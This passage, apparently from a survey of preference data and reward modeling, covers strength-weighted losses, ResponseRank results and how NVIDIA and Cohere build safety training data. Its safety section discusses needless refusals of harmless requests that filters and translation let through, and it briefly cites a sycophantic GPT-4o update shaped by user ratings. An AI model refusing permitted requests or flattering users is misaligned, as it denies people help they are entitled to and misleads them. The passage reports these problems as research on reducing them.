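Labelers make the most mistakes on close pairs, and this loss gives those pairs the least weight. But a mistake on a "much better" pair counts three times as much as one on a "slightly better" pair.

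Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use strength differently. Their method sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger margins. For k comparisons with margins m₁ to mₖ, in that order, it maximises the product over j of:

e^(mⱼ) / (1 + e^(mⱼ) + … + e^(mₖ))

With a single comparison, the product is the Bradley-Terry probability. With two comparisons, it is 0.49 if the stronger preference has a margin of 2 and the weaker one a margin of 1, but 0.22 if the margins are swapped.

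The method needs only the preferences ranked by strength, so it can use indirect signs such as response time. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear favourite. The researchers compare times only within one annotator's work because some people are slower than others. In simulations, the method matched an ordinary reward model while using 61 to 83% of the data. The researchers then tried three signs of strength on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair.

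| Use of the extra information | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Loss multiplied by strength (HelpSteer2-Preference) | 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% without |
| Ranking by stated strength (Kaufmann and colleagues) | 0.6 points higher on RewardBench 2, not statistically significant |
| Ranking by agreement among annotators (Kaufmann and colleagues) | 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 |
| Ranking by response time (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Performed poorly |
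| Reward model trained to write out annotators' reasons (HelpSteer2-Preference) | 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% when trained to give only the verdict |

Response times may have failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which takes time however clear the preference is. They might work better with a simpler task. Agreement between annotators was the most useful sign, and with it the method matched the ordinary reward model using about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement requires several judgements per pair, so the saving benefits developers who already pay for several annotators per pair.

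The evidence that the strength-weighted loss helps is modest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that gains on RewardBench above about 80% often don't carry over to other benchmarks. *HelpSteer2-Preference* applied the same weighting to DPO, and the model scored 52.9 on Arena Hard, compared with 52.8 without it.

The result for written reasons may not generalize either, because it came from a model trained to imitate free-form explanations on fewer than 7,000 pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used reinforcement learning on 164,000 pairs and reports better results than generative reward models built on the same base model but trained only on which response won.

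### Written policies and borderline safety requests

The HelpSteer3 collection excluded potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so a reward model trained on its careful human labels learns little about when to refuse. NVIDIA relies mainly on synthetic data to teach this. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), classifiers first select how the model should treat each prompt. The options include refusing with a short explanation, offering a helpline, and answering the harmless part of a request while ignoring the rest. A model then writes reasoning that applies the policy, followed by a response consistent with it. Finally, a moderation classifier removes unsafe responses.

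This addresses a weakness of pairwise safety labels, which can mark the less harmful of two unsafe responses as chosen. But the last filter catches only unsafe responses. It would catch a response that disclosed a singer's address, but it would let through a needless refusal to explain how to write to the singer's fan club. NVIDIA adds a reinforcement learning task designed to reduce over-refusal, which may correct some of these errors later.

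Translation can also copy a wrong decision about a prompt into other languages. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reused the 45,000 safety examples from Nemotron 3 Super and added about 90,000 translations into six languages, an average of two per English example. It translated each one back into English and removed those that differed too much from the original, about 10 to 15% per language. This check catches bad translations, but not needless refusals that were translated accurately.

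Cohere relies more on people. Its safety annotators are employees and outside specialists trained in the company's safety concepts, and it combines their labels with automated ones. Cohere separates examples the model should refuse from those the model should answer, so that it can adjust the balance between them during training. The examples to answer include factual questions about sensitive topics and harmless requests worded like dangerous ones.

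Cohere uses SFT to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests and preference pairs to teach it to be helpful, and it gives the two losses equal weight. The company reports that SFT was more efficient at making the model safe and that preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal, both in models with 8 billion and 111 billion parameters. It also excludes apologies from preferred refusals, which avoids the habit that Chehbouni and colleagues observed in models trained on HH-RLHF.

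The right label can also depend on the customer. Command A has a strict mode that avoids sensitive topics and a contextual mode that can discuss them. A factual answer about self-harm statistics is correct in contextual mode but a violation in strict mode, so a safety label is incomplete unless it records which rules applied.

Neither company's description of its safety data isolates the effect of these choices, so outside readers cannot tell from the descriptions whether a model applying a written policy produces fewer wrong labels than trained annotators do.

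### The leading closed models

Much less is public about how the leading closed models are trained. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists to annotate data in 2025, although they had the strongest models. This suggests that these companies consider expert labels worth paying for, but it doesn't show how many people judge each example, what happens to ties, or how often labels are wrong.

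More specific disclosures usually concern one incident or technique. OpenAI described how user ratings contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting, but neither account gives an error rate for the company's preference data. Estimates of label noise therefore come almost entirely from public datasets, many of them older than HelpSteer3 and collected with fewer checks. The error rate in the data behind the most widely used models could be much lower, or the remaining errors could be ones that the companies' annotators and models both make.
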